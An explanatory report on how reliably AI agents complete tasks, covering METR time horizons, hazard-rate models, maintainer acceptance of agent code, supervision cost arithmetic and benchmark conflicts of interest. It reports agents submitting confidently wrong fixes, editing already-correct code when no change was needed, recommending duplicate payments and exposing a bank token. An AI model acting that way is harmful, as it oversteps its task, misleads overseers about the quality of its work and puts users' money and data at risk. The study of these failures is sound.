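Most agents coped well with tool failures, such as timed-out requests, but had more trouble with reworded instructions. The paraphrases imitated how ordinary users write, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that even the agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 77% of its accuracy when instructions were reworded this way. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so part of the drop could come from details it made unclear.

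If an agent passes 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence, its confidence is right on average but doesn't help identify which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent was more confident on a task it passed than on one it failed. Guessing would give 50%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 72% and GPT-5.2 scored 57%.

People have to review less of an agent's work when its mistakes are easier to pick out. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on audits of patient records, where GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach the same target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Claude Sonnet 5.

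The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the choice of scales. Most agents already score close to 1 on handling tool faults, so that measure can hardly rise. The formula for consistent outcomes gives a score of 0.64 both to an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task and to one with a 90% chance. An agent can therefore fail far less often while its reliability score stays flat. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately designed the measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise the scores.

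Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper* that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. Extended in a straight line, the trend would reach full reliability in about three years, but they doubt it will continue, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and no models from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable generations. It is good evidence that higher accuracy did not bring equal gains in consistency up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the leading agents at the end of that year.

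### Wrong in the same way every time

The least accurate agent on GAIA passed 12.9% of the time and the most accurate passed 79.2% of the time, but both scored 0.84 for consistency of outcomes. The least accurate agent earned that score because it nearly always failed.

This score also doesn't measure whether the failures are alike. Eight wrong ratios for Kenvue count as perfectly consistent whether they all differ or are all 15.3. A user who doesn't know the right answer can easily tell that something is wrong when the numbers differ, but eight identical numbers seem to confirm one another.

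Mehta's coding study shows how common repeated failure can be. Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a task on which an agent submits a fix in all five runs and every fix fails:

| Model | Runs with a submitted fix | Runs with a working fix | Tasks with five failed fixes (of 50) | Share of failed runs on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
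| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

A company that monitored only whether its agent submitted a fix would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last, although Gemini fixed more bugs. Gemini's failures were easier to notice because it often ran out of steps without submitting anything.

In one task, the astronomy software Astropy silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion. Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future, and all five of its fixes failed. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way, and its five fixes also failed. Projects often warn users before changing how their software behaves, so this reading was plausible and the mistake is hard to spot without running the tests.

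A tendency to act when no action is needed may contribute. Mehta gave the agents ten tasks in which the bug was already fixed, along with the original bug report. Every model edited the already correct code in most of its runs. GPT-5 did so least often, in 60% of runs.

An advantage of consistent failure is that people who discover it can keep those tasks away from the agent or work on the cause. But discovering it requires a check that doesn't rely on the agent's runs agreeing with each other. Asking a different model can help, because on 16 of the 50 tasks, only one of the four models produced five failed fixes. It would help less on the seven tasks where at least three models did. On eight tasks, no model succeeded in any run. Faulty tests may explain some of those failures, but agreement between the models would not have been evidence that their fixes worked.

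## How success falls as tasks get longer

Repeated runs show how often an agent passes the same task, but not how its chances change as tasks get longer. According to a common argument, even a very accurate agent will fail most long tasks. The argument has three premises:

- The agent gets each step right with the same probability, p.
- The steps are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another.
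- A single error ruins the task.

If all three hold, the agent completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than 1% of 500-step tasks.

### Testing the premises

The arithmetic is correct, but agents can notice and repair errors. If a program crashes, the agent sees the error message and can fix the code, so only the errors it leaves unfixed can make it fail the task.

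Errors also cluster within runs. An agent that misunderstands a task may make many mistakes, while one that understands it may make none. As a result, more runs have no errors than if the same number of errors were scattered at random across runs.

Steps differ in importance too. In the Kenvue task, opening an irrelevant spreadsheet costs the agent one step, but copying the wrong earnings figure ruins the answer. Some invented cases show how much each change matters for an agent that gets 99% of steps right on average:

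| Assumption about a 100-step task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All three premises hold | 37% |
| The agent repairs four out of five errors | 82% |
| Half the tasks produce no errors, and the other half produce errors at 2% of steps | 57% |
| Only ten of the steps can ruin the task | 90% |

The argument can also overestimate success on long tasks. Long tasks may contain harder steps, and an agent may lose details when its harness summarizes the earlier part of a run. An agent that succeeds on 99% of the steps in short tasks may therefore succeed on a smaller share in long ones.

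### Why passing runs have fewer steps

Results from APEX-Agents seem to support the idea that every extra step makes failure more likely. Vidgen and colleagues found that when an agent passed a task in some runs and failed it in others, the passing runs took 5.95 fewer steps on average.

This compares the same agent on the same task, so harder tasks can't explain the difference. But it doesn't show that taking fewer steps causes success, because running into trouble can cause extra steps. For example, an agent that can't find a file keeps searching. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that successful runs avoid repeating unproductive tool calls.

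Runs that reach the 250-step limit also raise the average length of failed runs. If a typical run took 50 steps and 3% of failed runs reached the limit, those runs alone would add six steps to the average for failures. Making an agent stop earlier could lower its pass rate if the agent skipped a check that would have caught a mistake.

Step counts are also hard to compare between agents. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 19 steps and passed 18.4% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 54 steps and passed 24.0%. The pⁿ formula implies error rates of about 8.5% per step for Claude and 2.6% for Gemini. But agents divide work into steps differently, and Claude averaged 27 tool calls in its 19 steps.

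### A half-life measured in human time

One way around this problem is to measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work the task contains. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard.

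With a constant hazard, success halves with each fixed length of task, much as a radioactive material decays. If T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^(t/T).

An agent with a 50% chance of success on one-hour tasks would have a 25% chance on two-hour tasks and 12.5% on three-hour tasks. If T is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, the length at which it succeeds with probability s is T × ln(s)/ln(0.5). When T is one hour, this gives about 19 minutes for 80% success (0.322 × T) and about 52 seconds for 99% (0.0145 × T).

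Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, all of which must succeed. The parts don't have to be equal, because only their total length matters. The model implies that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Ord found that it fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

### METR's time horizon

Those data came from METR's work on time horizons, a measure that Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent succeeds with a given probability.

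METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate if it has no reliable times. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

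Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success threshold. In March, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

METR published an update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success threshold. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

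*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, using extrapolations from METR's chart and OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Naam's extrapolated estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. These extrapolations are not METR measurements, and the internal tasks differ from METR's, so the gap can't be attributed to task length alone.

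### How far to trust the horizons

A time horizon of one week refers to tasks that take people a week. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Horizons also vary with the type of work, so a one-week horizon does not mean that the agent can do half of all week-long work. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Its human testers also had little background on each project, so they may have needed much longer than someone who already worked on it.

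The exact values are uncertain because long tasks are scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite took 16 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The November suite added much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

Results on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so removing the failures on short tasks made the whole curve steeper.

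The trend is more robust than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The chart is therefore more reliable for forecasting progress than for deciding which tasks to give an agent today.

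### Whether the hazard is constant

The gap between Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons is weak evidence against a constant hazard. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours instead of one, but both horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve.

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea more directly by fitting METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on. Its shape parameter, κ, is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a falling one. κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans.

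This persuaded Ord to drop the constant-hazard model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Using a κ of 0.6, which Ord considers typical, changes the predictions for an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon:

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Length at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
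| Success on two-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% |

A falling hazard therefore raises predicted success on long tasks but makes very high reliability harder to reach. If horizons at all success rates kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% success on one-hour tasks about 22 months after reaching 50% under a constant hazard, and about three years after under the falling one.

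Hamilton's result doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. METR's data record whether a run passed, not when it went wrong, so the hazard is estimated by comparing pass rates on short tasks with those on different, longer ones. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall hazard fall even if it is constant within each task. If an agent had a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the other half, it would pass 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, a 45% pass rate on one-hour tasks would fall to 20% on two-hour tasks.

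METR's results for GPT-5 are good evidence of such a mixture. The model had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, never passed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. How long a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for an agent.

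Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reached a similar conclusion from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Under a constant hazard, the success rate of an agent with a one-hour half-life should drop from 98% to 71% between those two lengths. The result also means lengthening a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

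These results make a constant hazard rate a poor guide to success on tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon, but they don't establish which curve should replace it. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 language models and found that each fitted half of them better. Ord notes, however, that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does.

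More data could settle this, but METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks in each range were impossible to pass, no agent could reach a 99% pass rate at any length.

### What a single pass rate hides

A benchmark's overall pass rate combines results from tasks of different lengths. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks of each of three lengths, and two agents attempt them all:

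| Human time per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 40% |
| **All tasks** | **50%** | **50%** |

Agents A and B have the same pass rate and the same 50% horizon, but B completes four times as many of the long tasks. If 80% of the tasks took ten minutes and the rest were split evenly between the other two lengths, A would score 78% and B 57%.

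You can't work out both an agent's horizon and how steeply its success falls from an overall score alone. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had only overall scores for some benchmarks, so it assumed that success on them fell as steeply as on METR's own tasks and calculated the horizon from there. That method would give agents A and B the same horizon.

Vidgen and colleagues report APEX-Agents results by profession rather than by task length. Experts estimated that tasks would take an average of 1.36 hours in banking, 1.69 hours in consulting and 2.40 hours in law. Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well in law (25.9%) as in banking (26.7%), and Gemini 3 Pro did better in law (23.9%) than in banking (18.8%). If each task took its profession's average time, a constant hazard fitted to Flash's banking result would put its pass rate in law at only about 10%.

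Task length may still matter within each profession, since a long valuation is probably harder than a short one. But the comparison between professions shows that an agent's success on one-hour banking tasks is a poor predictor of its success on two-hour legal tasks. A law firm would learn more from separate pass rates for short and long legal tasks than from the overall score or a time horizon measured on software tasks.

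## Whether a high pass rate shows an agent can work alone

Suppose a bank reads that Gemini 4 Carbon passed 84.2% of its runs on APEX-Agents, and decides to give it an analyst's work without anyone checking the results. The decision relies on four premises:

1. Work that passes the benchmark's grader is work the bank would accept.
2. The benchmark's tasks resemble the tasks in the job.
3. An agent that succeeds without help in a test can work without supervision.
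4. An agent that can do the job's tasks can do the job.

The bank needs all four. An agent could do excellent work on realistic tasks and still need a reviewer because its few mistakes are expensive.

### Whether passed work is acceptable work

METR tested this for software in March 2026. It asked four maintainers of open-source projects, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Those three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They accepted it or asked for revisions, much as they would in their own projects, and gave a reason.

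Maintainers can also reject good work, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their pass rate on the automated tests, on average. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

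| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The change passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would accept it | 23% |
| Maintainers would accept it, after the adjustment | 33% |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' passing changes, compared with 68% of the human ones. Some of the rejected changes fixed the bug, but their code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any change that the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so missing finishing touches don't explain the whole gap.

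The size of the gap is uncertain because the adjustment relies on only 47 human changes. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, so the gap could be from about 15 to 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, which would make the gap look too large. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

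METR does not claim that agents are fundamentally unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work after a reviewer's comments, as a human developer usually would. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The gap seemed to grow by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence is weak. Among models that were the best available at release, the gap grew by 4.1 points a year, which was not statistically significant.

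More recent models still score much lower when the standard is whether a project would merge their code. FrontierCode is a benchmark of 150 open-source tasks on which a change must be correct, well tested, limited to what the task requires and consistent with the project's conventions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Mercor's list of FrontierCode results with 54.6%, but it scores 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks differ, and models may remember some of the older ones, so stricter grading isn't the only reason for the gap. Still, a nearly perfect score on automated tests doesn't mean that nearly all of a model's code is ready to merge.

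A correction measured on old models may not work for new ones. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of freelance projects, with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Human reviewers normally grade the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace them with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of older models' work, as human reviewers had. They then applied it to two newer models:

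| Model | Human reviewers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models well but greatly overstated how much of the newer models' work was acceptable. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in professional software to notice this, which agents are still bad at.

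The size of this gap for APEX-Agents is unknown. Vidgen and colleagues compared their judge's marks on rubric criteria with experts' marks, but did not ask whether a partner at a bank or law firm would have used the work.

### Whether the tasks resemble the job's

GDPval and the RLI both compare AI work with a professional's, but the same models get very different scores:

| Model | GDPval, public tasks | Remote Labor Index |
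|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 20.8% |

The GDPval scores come from Mercor's own runs on 213 tasks, and the best was 88.3%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the RLI scores from Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored highest at 41.3%.

In GDPval, each task starts from an expert's clear request with the necessary files, and other experts judge the results blind. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* instead uses 240 of the 550 projects collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork. Each has a client's brief, the input files and the work that the freelancer delivered. Three reviewers decide by majority vote whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work meets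 this standard.

Longer projects do not seem to explain the RLI's lower scores. Half of its projects take people more than 11.5 hours, while GDPval's tasks take seven hours on average. But the Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the RLI did not fall as human completion time rose, unlike in METR's work on time horizons. Agents took minutes to finish some coding projects that would take people hours, but they could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as testing a real-time game.

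The kind of work probably matters more. Many RLI projects involve 3D modelling, architecture, animation or audio, so an agent has to operate specialized software and judge how the result looks or sounds. The whole delivery also has to be usable. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the first agents' failures involved amateurish work, 35.7% incomplete deliveries and 17.6% corrupt or wrong files, with some projects failing in several ways.

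Some of the gap could also come from grading. OpenAI's original GDPval scores were win rates against human experts, but it isn't clear from Mercor's list whether its scores are also win rates. If a model did the grading, its grades may have been too high, as the AI judge's were for the RLI.

The RLI's best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. Part of the rise up to July came from a better setup. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. By July, Claude Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for up to 24 hours, with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized its work as a demanding client would, and Fable 5 revised it in response. The Center for AI Safety reports that this loop improved results but doesn't say by how much.

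Neither benchmark is a random sample of work. The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out projects that involve physical labor, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to judge. Even within GDPval's 44 occupations, scores depend on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on GDPval but 75.8% on an extended version for which Mercor's experts wrote 132 new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or some of the public ones may have been in the model's training data.

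An organization can avoid much of this problem by testing agents on its own work. Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. The rubric gives partial credit, so this score isn't comparable with the 84.2% on APEX-Agents, which uses all-or-nothing scoring. In a later test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. One small research institute's work isn't representative of other workplaces, but the result is strong evidence about that institute's own tasks, and an employer needs this kind of evidence about its own.

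### What makes a human baseline fair

A score is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline, meaning people's results on the same tasks. Without the 68% baseline for human code, METR would have concluded that the agents fell short by 35 points instead of 24.

APEX-Agents has no baseline score from professionals new to the tasks. If they would pass 80%, Gemini 4 Carbon's 84.2% is slightly better than their score. If they would pass 97%, the agent fails about five times as often as they do.

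The RLI compares an agent's work with a freelancer's, but a second freelancer wouldn't score 100% on that comparison. If two freelancers are equally good and ties count as successes, each should match or beat the other at least half the time. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is therefore closer to these freelancers' level than it seems. How close depends on how often reviewers would call two professionals' work equally good, and Scale Labs lists no score for a second freelancer.

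Several conditions make a comparison between people and agents fair:

| Condition | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Both get the same files, tools and instructions. | An analyst who can call the client has an easier task. |
| The people do this kind of work and have a reason to try. | Unqualified or bored volunteers make the agent look good. |
| The people did not write the task. | Task writers already know where the answer is. |
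| The grader doesn't know whose work it is. | Graders may favor people or a familiar model. |
| Both get the same chances to revise. | METR's agents had one attempt, while developers usually revise their code after a review. |

The comparison should also include time and cost. Freelancers earned $200 or less on half of the RLI projects, so an agent that spends close to its $150 limit saves the client little money on many of them.

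### Whether supervision can be dropped

Even an agent that does as well as a professional on realistic tasks will sometimes fail. Whether a person should check its work depends on how long the check takes and how much harm an unnoticed failure would do.

Suppose a task takes a person time T. If they delegate it, they spend time r checking the result and redo the task whenever the agent has failed. With a pass rate of p, the expected time is r + (1 − p)T. This is less than T only if

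r < p × T.

In the test with 96 APEX-Agents tasks, experts took an average of 82 minutes per task. Delegating a task therefore saves time if checking the result takes less than about 20 minutes at a pass rate of 24.0%, or less than 69 minutes at 84.2%.

These limits assume that the check catches every failure and never rejects good work. They leave out the time it takes to write the request and the value of failed attempts that someone could repair. They also assume that the agent is equally good at short and long tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 30 minutes and the agent always passes them, while the other half take 134 minutes and it always fails them. The average time is again 82 minutes and the pass rate is 50%, so the formula gives a limit of 41 minutes. But the agent saves 30 minutes of work on half the tasks and none on the others, so the real limit is 15 minutes.

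Skipping the check saves r on every task, but then every failure goes unnoticed. If an unnoticed failure costs the equivalent of L hours of work in total, leaving out a perfect check is worthwhile only when

L < T + r / (1 − p).

For an 82-minute task and a 20-minute check, the limits are:

| Pass rate | Skip the check only if an unnoticed failure costs less than |
|---|---|
| 84.2% | 3.5 hours |
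| 95% | 8 hours |
| 99% | 35 hours |

No single pass rate makes supervision unnecessary for every task, because some mistakes do more harm than others. A wrong valuation in a bid for a company could easily cost more than 35 hours of work, so a bank might sensibly check even an agent that passes 99% of the time. A disappointing restaurant recommendation does much less harm.

The time a check takes also depends on what the agent delivers. If it delivers a price-to-earnings ratio for Kenvue alone, checking it requires finding the same two numbers the agent needed, which is nearly the whole task. The check may take a minute if the agent also names the files and cells it used.

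This kind of omission strongly affected results on ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks that the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners released in November 2026. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports 53,100 runs of 12 models in five harnesses. The tasks draw on more than 10 million user requests and typically combine a short message with a folder of nearly 200 emails, receipts, spreadsheets and other files. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its runs.

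In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group dinner. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that 522 of 531 runs chose the right one, but only 152 met every requirement. Another 331 failed solely because the answer didn't name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. Without that requirement, the pass rate on this task would have been 91% instead of 29%. The requirement makes sense for an agent whose work a person has to check, though it may seem pedantic to someone who only wants a restaurant.

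ShellBench also has 381 safety criteria, which cover matters such as suspicious payment requests and confidential data. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of all runs failed at least one. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments in 40.3% of attempts. In another, they failed to identify and withhold a sensitive bank token in 18.6% of attempts.

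Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 failed a safety check. A person who checked only whether the answer was right would miss these runs, which are about 31% of all unsafe runs. A perfect check, as in the formulas above, would have to cover what the agent revealed or recommended as well as its main answer. The 15.7% is an average that includes weaker models, so the rate for the leading ones may be lower. It also depends on how many safety criteria the builders wrote per task, about four here.

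A firm doesn't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. In their study of patient-record audits, Chatrath and colleagues had the agent state its confidence and sent only the less confident cases to a person. If the agent handles a share c of cases alone and gets a share a of those right, while reviewers get a share h of the rest right, then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

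If an agent handles 70% of cases alone with 80% accuracy, and reviewers handle the rest with 90% accuracy, the overall accuracy is 83%. How much work people can leave to the agent therefore depends on both its pass rate and how well its confidence predicts its mistakes.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the reviewers were 90% accurate and did not measure their accuracy. Under that assumption, review could not raise reliability above 90%, because the agents were less accurate than the reviewers even on the cases where the agents were most confident. A hospital that needed 95% reliability would first need more accurate reviewers. The researchers chose the threshold using half of the 750 cases and tested it on the other half, to guard against a lucky choice. A firm could do the same with its own cases and also measure its reviewers' accuracy.

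Companies that use many agents may not have enough time to review their work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A 20-minute check can therefore be worthwhile for each task even when nobody has time to do all the checks. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring whole sequences of tasks. This changed how they supervised agents, but it doesn't show that agents no longer need supervision.

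### Whether doing the tasks is doing the job

Even when delegation works well, it saves only part of a professional's time. With a pass rate of 84.2% and a 20-minute check, an 82-minute task takes a person about 33 minutes on average, a saving of 60%. In Mercor's survey, core activities took up 47% of professionals' working time. If all of that work resembled APEX-Agents tasks, the agent would save about 28% of the working week. A team of ten analysts could then do the work of nearly 14, or shrink to just over seven and do the same work as before. The pass rate can't show which would happen, because that depends on how much more analysis clients would buy.

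A job can also change when agents take over some of its tasks and people do the rest. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and that its hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. Anthropic is an AI developer that has reorganized its work around agents, so other employers may change more slowly or in different ways.

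Commentators have often used low scores to argue that jobs are safe for now. In January 2026, TechInformed contrasted the best APEX-Agents score, 24.0%, with Elon Musk's statement that AI could already do "probably half or more" of white-collar jobs. It concluded that companies would benefit more from giving agents limited tasks that people review than from automating whole roles. In June, when the best RLI score was 4.2%, Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who works on the RLI, as saying that agents were suitable for "augmentation, but not automation". Sehwag argued that companies should base decisions on what agents have demonstrably done rather than on projections.

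This was reasonable advice about the agents of the time. An agent that completes one project in 24 to a client's standard can't replace a freelancer, even if it does useful parts of the other 23. But Sehwag also did not expect "a rapid jump", and the best score rose to 15.8% within weeks and 41.3% by November. A plan for several years of hiring based on the June figure would have relied on a number that was out of date within a month.

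Hinchcliffe treats the speed of the gains as more important than the score at any one time, and argues that AI may automate work faster than economies can create new jobs and train people for them. The RLI's best score has doubled about every three months since its launch. This can't continue for long, because two more doublings from 41.3% would exceed 100%. Hinchcliffe acknowledges this and notes that 41.3% is not the share of jobs AI will eliminate, because the projects exclude much of the human, legal and organizational side of employment.

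Both arguments treat the score as a proxy for employment, one now and the other in the future. The low-score argument is sound only for current agents and quickly becomes outdated. Rapid gains are a good reason to expect agents to do more tasks soon, but they don't establish that employers will need fewer people. In its July discussion of the RLI, the newsletter Import AI (2026) contrasts the expansion of AI's capabilities with the expansion of human comparative advantage, the work that people still do relatively better or more cheaply. If that work expands as fast as AI's capabilities, people can move to other tasks as agents take over the old ones.

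Evidence on employment is still limited. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. More than 40% of the firms expected future gains or losses. For most of those three years, agents could not complete even 5% of the RLI's projects, so the survey provides little evidence about the effects of current agents.

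OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, looks at the marketplace that the RLI's projects came from. It found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients who can automate part of a project may commission more ambitious ones, which would give some freelancers more work even as agents complete more of the old tasks. But freelancers who do other things could still have less work, even if AI-related projects are larger.

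## When the benchmark's builder has a stake in the result

An employer who relies on a published pass rate also relies on whoever produced it. Many agent benchmarks come from organizations that could gain from the results, in different ways:

| Builder | Example | Possible interest in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI, with GDPval | Making its own models look good |
| Data company | Mercor, with APEX-Agents | Selling training tasks to the developers it ranks |
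| Product company | Sierra, with τ-bench | Showing that models need the kind of product it sells |
| University group with commercial funding | Berkeley, with Agents' Last Exam | Keeping its sponsors' support |

A builder's stake in the result is a reason to look at which decisions the builder made and whether anyone else could have noticed a bad one, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

### Selling practice for the test

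Mercor earns most of its money from the kind of company it ranks. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google made four of the top five agents on November's APEX-Agents leaderboard. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile for investors, estimates that 60–70% of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts it hires.

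Mercor's leaderboard page also advertises more than 50,000 tasks "ready to train on today". The company's catalog, *Off-the-shelf data*, lists 2,620 APEX-Agents tasks, including 1,950 in finance, consulting and law. A developer can therefore buy about eight practice tasks for every task in the current test.

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that training the open model Qwen3.5-397B on 1,928 of the tasks Mercor sells raised the model's pass rate on the original 480 benchmark tasks from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training reinforces the attempts that score well. None of the training prompts or projects appear in the benchmark, so the model could not simply have memorized the answers from the training tasks.

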